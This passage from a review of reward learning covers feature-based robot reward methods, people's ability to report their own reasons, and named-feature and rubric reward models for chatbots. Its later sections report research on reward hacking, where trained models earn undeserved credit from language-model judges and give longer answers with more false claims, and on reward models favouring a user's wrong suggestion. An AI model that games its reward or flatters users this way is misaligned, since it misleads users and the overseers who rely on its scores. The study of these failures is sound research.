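Before the reversal, plain comparisons from the picking task alone had given 98 per cent accuracy with object data and 83 per cent with images. With images, accuracy then dropped to 17 per cent, far below chance, which shows that the model was relying on colour. Hwang and colleagues also adapted the method of Peng and colleagues by training the network to predict the reason separately, without limiting what else could explain a choice. This reached only 62 and 29 per cent in the two cube tests, so the gain came mostly from that limit.

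Which version of ReCouPLe works better depends on the data. The looser version scored only 63 and 43 per cent in the two cube tests, where a single reason explained every choice, but it did better than the strict version in the puck tests, where reasons varied. With images from four cube tasks instead of two, both versions reached 96 per cent on picking.

Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. When the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, accuracy on the reversed picking task rose from 73 to 91 per cent with reasons, and from 57 to 69 per cent without them. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was still 78 per cent. Policies trained on rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often in the tasks with reversed colours.

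In a separate set of tasks, accuracy on comparisons unlike those in training correlated at 0.92 with the policies' success. Accuracy on familiar comparisons predicts success much less well, as the cases of reward misidentification showed. But a program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and the reasons always named something that affected the reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

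### Correcting the feature list

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which uses words only to choose the features, then learns their weights from demonstrations through maximum-entropy IRL. After a person types a correction, a language model can add a missing feature, generalize an existing one, or remove an irrelevant one. It writes a short Python function to compute each new feature.

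The researchers illustrate this with five corrections in the coffee task:

1. The table has only a bowl on it. The person wrongly thinks the bowl matters and types "Go near the bowl", so the robot adds that feature.
2. A laptop appears. The person tells the robot not to spill coffee on it, and the robot adds laptop avoidance.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, and the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The person says to ignore the bowl, and the robot removes that feature.
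4. A phone lies next to the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied, although nothing on the list refers to phones.
5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The person objects, and the robot replaces laptop avoidance with avoidance of all electronic devices.

The fourth step is a problem for any method that relies on corrections, because people correct the behaviour they see, and they have nothing to correct when a faulty list happens to produce good behaviour.

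Gridworld tests started with seven kinds of faulty feature list and scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features fell to 0.59 when the list contained a feature that was too narrow. Another method, which had the language model list every feature it could and then remove the irrelevant ones, scored 0.43 when the original list was missing one feature and had one too many. Asking the same language model to rewrite the list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

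Twelve people then used FLEX and two of the rival methods with a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performing the task, understanding what they wanted and avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the method that starts from an exhaustive list, only the ratings for understanding differed significantly. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so these corrections, too, described a preference participants had been assigned. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence when given the participants' corrections along with expert demonstrations on a physical arm.

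The language model, GPT-4o, made mistakes even in the simple gridworlds. In 105 trials of each operation, it made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time when adding, 5.7 per cent when generalising and 3.8 per cent when removing. If these errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections would involve at least one error. Some errors would do little harm, because the reward learner can use demonstrations to give a superfluous feature a weight near 0. But it can't give any weight to a feature that the model failed to add or wrongly removed.

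FLEX also doesn't use what people say to adjust the weights of features already on its list. Someone who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" wants a larger weight on an existing feature, but FLEX learns weights from the demonstrations. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses one language model to identify the features a sentence refers to and another to estimate how much and in which direction their weights should change, and how confident to be in that change.

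### Letting a language model propose the features

Some methods don't need the person to name anything. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one called ALGAE. It gives a language model a person's demonstration and the path the robot would have taken under its current reward. The model names one feature that explains the difference and writes code for it. IRL then sets new weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

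They tested it on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. After training, they moved the relevant objects and scored the arm's paths from 0 to 1 on the true reward:

| What the person cared about | Random path | Learning from the raw state | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | ALGAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
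| Height above the table | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Upright cup | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Distance to the person | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

This experiment comes close to directly testing whether supplied features reduce unintended behaviour, because the researchers used few demonstrations, changed the scene after training, and scored behaviour. The learner with the raw state did about as badly as a random path, and every method with supplied features did better. However, a language model supplied the features. ALGAE also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true features to decide when its list was complete.

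When the language model proposed a whole list of features, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. For a walking robot in a cluttered room, it listed the robot's position relative to every object, which brings back the distractors that a short list is supposed to exclude. Peng and colleagues add that ALGAE works only if the language model's assumptions about the task match what the person wants. The FLEX paper reports the same limit. Its language model handles common preferences well, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but not personal or surprising ones.

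In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. The models agree on a few measurable features, write a function for each and estimate each feature's likely range. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.

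A linear reward depends only on feature totals, so the researchers don't need real trajectories to ask for preferences. They invent combinations of totals and ask about the pair on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. Because they draw each total independently, features that always occur together in practice can appear separately in the questions. This is a practical benefit of the linear form, but some of the invented combinations could never happen.

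The tests covered pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. The method's rewards matched the true reward's ranking of trajectories more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the language model often wrote a reward no better than one written without any description. So for these tasks, a description in words was a poor substitute for preferences. The main measure was agreement on rankings, and the preferences came from a program or another language model, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

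### From a name to a measurement

A person who says "Stay away from the laptop" hasn't specified how far, or whether height counts. In FLEX, the researchers supply much of this detail. Their instructions to the language model include sample code for a robot arm distance feature that measures horizontal distance and stops changing beyond 0.4 metres. If the language model copies this pattern and the person wanted the arm to stay a full metre away, the demonstrations can change the feature's weight but not its cut-off.

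Generalising a feature depends on labels that the researchers attached to each object. In one gridworld, the stove and kettle are labelled "heat source", and the stove, kettle and fridge are all labelled "appliance". If the language model generalises a warning about the stove to all appliances, the robot will avoid the fridge as well. *GIFT* (2026), which infers the intention behind demonstrations to handle new objects, has a similar weakness because language models vary unpredictably in how abstractly they describe the intention. The method also has no way to abstain when it is uncertain.

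Masked IRL measures how often a language model errs in choosing which of 19 numbers describing a scene are relevant to an instruction. With clear instructions, the model found every relevant number, but 21 per cent of its selections were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table", 47 per cent of its selections were irrelevant, and it missed 9 per cent of the relevant numbers.

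Hwang and colleagues then gave the language model the person's demonstration along with the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to complete the instruction. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". The model's suggestions included the right instruction 76 per cent of the time. With the completed instructions, the irrelevant share fell to 30 per cent, but the share of relevant numbers the model missed rose to 12 per cent.

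### Do people know their own reasons?

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people can often report what drives their choices, contrary to an influential view in psychology that they are mostly unaware of it and make up explanations afterwards. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

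Around half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, though accuracy varied widely from person to person. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers did after seeing all the same choices, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

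This is encouraging for methods that ask people for reasons, but participants could see the nine attributes throughout. The study doesn't show whether they could have named an attribute missing from the list. It also raises a problem for linear rewards, because only 40 per cent of participants chose by weighting all the attributes and adding them up. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they cared about most.

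People can also name too many features. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features people said they had used with those that predicted their decisions. People who relied on very few features tended to report more as relevant than they used. For a method that swaps unmentioned features, this error is safer than leaving out a relevant feature, because the learner only makes fewer swaps.

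People can even give reasons for a choice they didn't make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and, in 200 trials, secretly switched their choice afterwards. Some participants didn't notice and justified the answer they had rejected. A learner that treats every stated reason as correct has no protection against such justifications, or against a sincere mistake like "Go near the bowl", which stayed on FLEX's list until the person withdrew it.

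Some preferences may be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimates how much of people's judgements a set of named criteria fails to capture. The average was 15 per cent across seven tasks in which people picked winners from a group and 21 per cent across 21 tasks in which they judged items individually, but the difference was not statistically significant. Careless or inconsistent judging doesn't seem to be the cause, because for decisions on conference papers, the criteria missed about as much when the reviewers were unanimous as when they disagreed.

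## What if the features are right but people demonstrate some of them poorly?

A robot with a complete list of features still has to learn their weights from what people do, and people can't control everything at once. The coffee robot that went too close to the laptop had distance from the laptop on its list, but its teacher had been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified, because the human input gives little information about how much it matters.

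### Corrections that change too much

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier form of this problem. According to its abstract, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users' corrections don't isolate what the robot is doing wrong. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. A robot that updates every weight then learns that the person likes the cup tilted.

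The robot scales all features to the same range, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push changes the scaled height by 0.4 and the scaled tilt by 0.1, the robot updates only the weight on height.

In one simulation in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. They had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two update rules did equally well.

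Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one weight at a time gave significantly more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, the robot handled the cup's angle better but its height worse. Updates in the wrong direction were rarer in both tasks. However, people didn't push for less time or with less force, and the robot's paths during the corrections were no better overall.

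An accidental change gives the robot evidence of a preference the person doesn't have, whereas neglect leaves the demonstrations without evidence of a preference the person does have.

### Indifferent or distracted?

Suppose the cup passes 15 centimetres from a colleague in one demonstration and 60 in the next. The demonstrator may not mind how close it gets, or may have been watching the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, expresses this ambiguity by giving each feature its own β in the maximum-entropy formula:

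P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + β_kw_kφ_k(τ))

In Bobu and colleagues' work, a single β measured how well the whole feature list explained a person's behaviour. Here, βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. For the distance to the colleague, wᵢ is 0 if the demonstrator doesn't care about it, and βᵢ is 0 if they care but weren't paying attention. The formula contains only the product βᵢwᵢ, which is 0 in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two explanations. An ordinary learner uses the same β for every feature, so it treats a feature the person neglected as one they don't care about.

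Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study limited attention in a simulated driving game. Drivers lose 100 points for hitting a parked car, and a car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver who tends strongly to overlook ice goes straight across it and risks hitting the parked cars, even though the penalty for a crash is the same for every driver. Banerjee and colleagues argue that standard IRL can't be relied on to recover such decisions, because it assumes unlimited attention. Their own method infers what a driver overlooks, but it requires the driver's reward as an input. A reward learner has neither the reward nor a record of what the person overlooked, so it needs some other information.

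### Using variation to find neglected features

Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people who are controlling a feature tend to keep it fairly constant. Suppose the coffee robot has three features and five demonstrations:

| Feature | Standard deviation across demonstrations | True weight | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 5 cm | 0.6 | Well taught |
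| Distance to the colleague | 19 cm | 0.6 | Underspecified |
| Distance to an apple | 19 cm | 0 | Irrelevant |

The normal amount of variation depends on the feature and the scene, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to each possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies with and without attention. They found that the variances roughly follow chi-squared distributions. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is typically 10 centimetres with attention and 20 without. A standard deviation of 5 centimetres is then about 11 times as likely if the demonstrator was attending to the feature, and one of 19 is about 14 times as likely if they weren't. The robot can trust what it learned about the laptop, but not about the colleague or the apple.

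The distances to the colleague and the apple vary equally, so the robot can't use variation to tell the two features apart. The method therefore gives a language model a description of the task and asks it which features a typical person would consider necessary. If the model's answer leaves out the apple, the robot only has to ask about the colleague.

Low variation can also be misleading. If the colleague sits right beside the laptop, someone who carefully avoids the laptop also keeps a steady distance from the colleague, and the robot concludes that both features were taught well. The method assumes that features vary independently given which ones the demonstrator attended to, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. A feature may also stay constant because nothing in the scene makes it change. The paper lists this among the causes of underspecification,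 but a detector that looks for high variation would probably miss it.

### Asking for another demonstration

Next, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The learner fits one set of weights to the old and new demonstrations together, but assumes the person paid attention to different features in each set. In the example, it sets β high for the laptop and low for the colleague in the old demonstrations, and the other way round in the new ones. The laptop's weight then comes mainly from the old demonstrations and the colleague's from the new ones. If the demonstrator cares about the colleague, the new paths should consistently keep away from the colleague. If not, their distance from the colleague should still vary and the colleague's weight should stay near 0.

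Merker and colleagues first tested this in a simulated coffee task with four relevant features. A program gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The researchers used each learned reward to pick 20 paths from a fixed set, then averaged the paths' true reward. Whichever single feature the program had ignored, asking about the features the method flagged worked better than asking about random ones. With two ignored features, the method still did better, but how much better depended on the pair. The method also worked with four irrelevant objects present. Picking from a fixed set is an easier test than letting a planner search for its own path.

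Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. The researchers told them that all four features mattered. Before each set of three demonstrations, participants received one of three kinds of request. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the paths that the learned reward selected, as a fraction of the range from the worst path to the best:

| Request | Change in reward |
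|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot first showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| The robot named the underspecified feature | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations helped only when the robot named the feature, and the gain was just 2 per cent of the range. That gain also depended on the changed assumptions about attention. Without them, naming the feature gave −0.017, about the same as the other requests. When the researchers made the same assumptions for all three requests, the differences were no longer significant. But those assumptions are justified only if participants focused on the right feature, and those who had watched the robot's path often misidentified it.

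The wording of the request also caused a problem. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants stayed as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and went closer than they had under the other requests. With guidance, the standard deviation across participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop feature and from 0.022 to 0.099 for distance to the person.

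Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five of the 12 preferred it, but another five preferred to see the robot's path, which some described as a concrete behaviour to repair.

The study tested only part of the method. Every participant's demonstrations were added to the same initial set, and the robot always named the right feature. Because participants knew that all four features mattered, the study couldn't show whether the method recognises when someone really doesn't care about a feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

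### Asking for a choice instead

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, their follow-up from October 2026, Merker and colleagues have the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. The robot starts with the probabilities it has assigned to different weights after the demonstrations, and changes them before asking anything:

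- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned.
- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and treats all permitted weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights near 0. A language model judges each feature ten times, and the robot holds the weight more tightly the more often the model calls the feature irrelevant.

The robot then chooses the pair of paths for which the person's answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. In the example with the apple, suppose the two paths in each pair differ in only one distance, by 40 centimetres, and distances are measured in tens of centimetres. The laptop's weight is settled at 0.6, so the robot already predicts with a probability of 0.92 that the person will choose the path further from the laptop. The apple's weight is settled at 0, so the robot gives each path in that pair a probability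 of 0.5. Because both weights are already settled, neither answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty.

Suppose the weight for the colleague is equally likely to be −0.6, 0 or 0.6. The person would then choose the path further from the colleague with probability 0.08, 0.5 or 0.92 respectively, so the choice provides 0.39 bits of information about the weight on average. If the person chooses that path, the probability that the weight is 0.6 rises from 33 to 61 per cent.

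Suppose the robot had kept what it learned from the careless demonstrations, and considered a weight of 0 to be 80 per cent likely and the other two weights 10 per cent each. The same question would provide only 0.12 bits, and the same answer would raise the probability of a weight of 0.6 from 10 to 18 per cent. The robot would have less reason to ask about the colleague and would learn more slowly from the answer.

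Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, the coffee task and one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, their method beat standard active preference learning by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a user could expect than the largest gain, 30.8 per cent, which came after four questions in the utensil scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

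Holding the irrelevant weights near 0 accounted for only part of the gain, which suggests that much of it came from discarding misleading estimates. But when the detector wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded a good estimate, so it began with a worse reward and needed answers to correct it.

### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when choosing. The learner then assumes the answer depends on that feature alone. In simulations with one underspecified feature, this worked well for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. The answers showed that the feature mattered, but not how much compared with the others. The weight vector's length can't exceed 1, so as one feature's weight grows, the others must shrink. If the colleague's weight reaches 0.9, the laptop's can't exceed 0.44.

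Ngui and colleagues suggest another way to learn such trade-offs. The person would move an object until the robot's path was only just acceptable, which would show how much the preference matters compared with avoiding a detour. They haven't tested this yet.

In a study of the October method, 12 people chose between simulated paths. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the changed starting probabilities and with and without an explanation of what to focus on. Each addition significantly improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the two together improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

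Adding explanations to standard preference learning helped in the study with real people but eventually made learning worse in the simulations. One likely reason is that the simulated person already attended to every feature, so focusing on one could only remove information. Real people can't attend to everything, so they have more to gain from having their attention directed.

Choosing between paths was also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, scoring 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the May study. The difference in overall workload was not significant. In both studies, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. A program also supplied the initial demonstrations, so neither study had people correct a reward learned from their own careless teaching.

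Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife near a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, standard preference learning still brought the knife substantially closer to the cat after ten questions than the new method did. The stove feature itself was flawed, and questions about its weight could not correct the flaw. It measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well.

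### The list must already be complete

Both 2026 methods assume a candidate list that already contains every relevant feature. If one is missing, the robot can't measure its variation or ask about it, and may ask about the wrong feature instead. For example, if someone steers around a phone that isn't on the list, they may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot asks about the laptop.

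The methods can also fail to learn a preference about a feature that is on the list. The language model is instructed to reject a feature if it is unclear whether it would affect behaviour in the task. This spares people pointless questions, but it makes unusual preferences harder to learn. Someone who does want the coffee kept away from the apple is never asked about it under the May method. The October method gives that feature a starting weight near 0 and uses its questions on other features. If the person is also told to focus on the colleague, their answers provide no information about the apple.

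## Do named features make reward models for language models harder to exploit?

Developers also use reward learning to train chatbots. The reward usually comes from a language model whose last layer computes it as a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers. Some developers instead use a short list of named features, such as accuracy, helpfulness or length. A program can measure length by counting words, but no formula can calculate how accurate or helpful a paragraph is, so a language model has to score those features.

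Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail, and the reward is 0.6 times the accuracy score plus 0.3 times the detail score:

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 9 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Long, with a serious error | 6 | 9 | 6.3 |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a 0.65 probability that a person would choose the short answer. If the long answer states its error so confidently that the judge gives it 8 for accuracy, its reward rises to 7.5, above that of the correct answer. The attributes and weights have not changed, so the fault lies entirely in the judge's scoring. A chatbot trained on this reward may learn to state errors confidently.

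### Thirteen attributes and a length count

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) named 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, relevance and bias, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature. Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, scores each attribute from 1 to 10, and the researchers fit the 14 weights to people's choices. For comparison, they also trained Flan-T5-XL as a standard reward model, which learned the whole reward from the same choices.

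Go and colleagues needed to know the true quality of thousands of answers to test what happens under optimisation. In place of human judgements, they used a third reward model trained on much more data. They relabelled the training choices with this model, then trained both of the reward models they were comparing on the new labels. Next, they generated 256 answers to each of 100 prompts and used each of the two models to select the highest-scoring answer from n of them. A larger n means stronger optimisation, because the n answers are more likely to include one that the reward model overrates.

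The table shows how closely the stand-in's scores for the selected answers followed the rival's scores as n grew. A rank correlation of 1 means the answers improved whenever the rival's score rose.

| Reward model | Conversations with an assistant | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On the forum questions, a higher score from the standard model was almost unrelated to whether the answers had improved. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the named attributes did even better (0.997 and 0.981), but that test was much easier because it involved choosing from at most 16 answers.

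Go and colleagues also asked another language model, Claude, to compare the best of 16 answers with a random one. On the conversations, Claude preferred the answer selected by named attributes to the random one 74 per cent of the time, and the standard model's selection 59 per cent. On the forum questions, the difference was within the margin of error.

Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from the list of features. A language model that judged only helpfulness reached 71 per cent on the conversations, which is not reliably different from the 74 per cent reached with the list. Go and colleagues suggest that the standard model had too few choices to learn from, while a language model that only has to answer a question about helpfulness can draw on its earlier training.

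Having only 14 weights made the reward more stable. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each model on separate halves of the data, and the copies with named attributes agreed much more closely than the standard ones. About 500 choices were enough to reach this agreement. But the weights are harder to interpret than the attribute names suggest. With Flan-T5 as the judge, relevance and readability received negative weights, presumably because the attributes overlap, not because people dislike relevant answers. Helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5 as the judge but almost none with Flan-T5.

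### Subtracting the length bias

A year later, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presented ArmoRM, which scores answers on 19 attributes. The scores come from a linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on ratings from eight datasets. A second network weights the attributes according to the user's request, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem. The reward for any one request is therefore a weighted sum of the scores, but the weights change from one request to the next.

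Most of the attribute scores rose with the length of the answer. The weights can't be negative, so any weighted sum of these scores would have favoured long answers too. Wang and colleagues corrected each score before adding them up:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose a separate λ for each attribute, so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

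On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the standard reward model it was built on. It gained most on difficult conversations and reasoning, and did slightly worse on ordinary conversations. The extra ratings may account for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues hoped that readable attributes would help prevent exploitation, but they didn't train a chatbot on the reward, so they couldn't see whether the correction still worked on the chatbot's own answers.

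### A separate list for every question

Newer methods use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to stating that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and a weight of 1 to suggesting asking a pharmacist. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so an answer that meets only the first gets 0.75. A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

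Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this holds up in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models, which had no influence on the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

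At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. They calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
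| New credit the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only about one medical criterion in ten. But training reinforces whatever earns credit, including responses the judge credits by mistake, and by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. The training reward kept rising even after the panel's scores had levelled off.

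Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36 per cent, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In the rest, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right general topic, but not the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of each kind without eliminating any kind.

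Training with the better judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, to 0.316, and the score was still rising when training ended. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of what it had gained.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

HealthBench also uses rubrics, so Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the better judge. When the panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of the questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers had changed as follows:

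| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Here the judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric itself was flawed. About 90 per cent of its weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was on errors and other things to avoid. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for things to include and fell slightly for things to avoid. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The theory of omitted attributes predicts this pattern, although Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

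The panel members are themselves language models and may share blind spots with the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. But the gap between the two ways of judging is large, and its direction was the same in all four main runs.

One proposed warning sign needs no panel. The model writes answers after seeing the rubric, and the test measures how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing it. This likelihood rises if training is working. In all four runs it closely followed the panel's scores, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge it stopped rising at roughly the right time. It can show when to stop training on a bad judge, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model with the rubric.

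*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead checks whether a stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't produce that pattern. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the model doesn't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

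### Factors that a model finds for itself

Some methods keep the weighted sum but have nobody name the features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the reward as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in one answer, and each Φ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative. The network learns both from people's choices, under an assumption that pushes most of these values towards 0. Suppose one factor responds to length, with a value of 5 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. If the factor does little to explain those choices, its weight may shrink to 0.01, and it then adds only 0.05 to the long answer's reward and 0.01 to the short one's.

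Duan and colleagues did not specify length as a feature in their method. They tested it on a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for theirs. Since the better answers in this test are shorter, a positive correlation suggests that some of the bias remains.

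They also trained a Llama model on the reward. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50 per cent of comparisons and the untrained model's in 22 per cent. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained model's answers 51 per cent of the time and the untrained model's 31 per cent. On eight standard benchmarks, the trained model improved on five and got slightly worse on three. The comparisons by GPT-4.1 and the experts show that training on this reward helped, but not how much the factors contributed, because they didn't include a model trained on a different reward.

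This approach is appealing because nobody has to think of every bias in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for a related method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They split the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and compute the reward from only one. They train a second network to predict people's choices from the other part, and adjust the split to make those predictions fail, so that anything useful has to end up in the first part. But if length predicts people's choices in the training data, the method cannot determine from that data whether length belongs with the useful information.

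People also lose some control when a model finds the factors, because a developer who knows that length shouldn't matter has no named weight to set to 0. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what the most important factors seemed to respond to, but these descriptions are guesses made after training.

### Which biases can a simple correction remove?

Another option is to keep a standard reward model and remove the attributes that people have identified as biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. To find the direction for length, they took the reward model's internal numbers for long correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. They subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction p of length 1. For any new answer with internal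 numbers h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p·h)p

The last layer computes the reward from the corrected numbers, so nothing along that direction can affect it.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, and several newer ones penalised them even when they were correct | Smaller |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | Smaller in all five models |
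| Position | Results varied by 2 to 28% with the position of the correct option | Significantly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | The models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24 to 63% of the time | Harmful agreement fell only at the cost of useful agreement or something else |
| Style of a particular language model | Individual correlations with reward reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size | Too complex for a linear correction, according to Fein and colleagues |

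The developers of the newer models tried to remove the bias towards long answers by selecting training data. As a side effect, the models penalise length and score some concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

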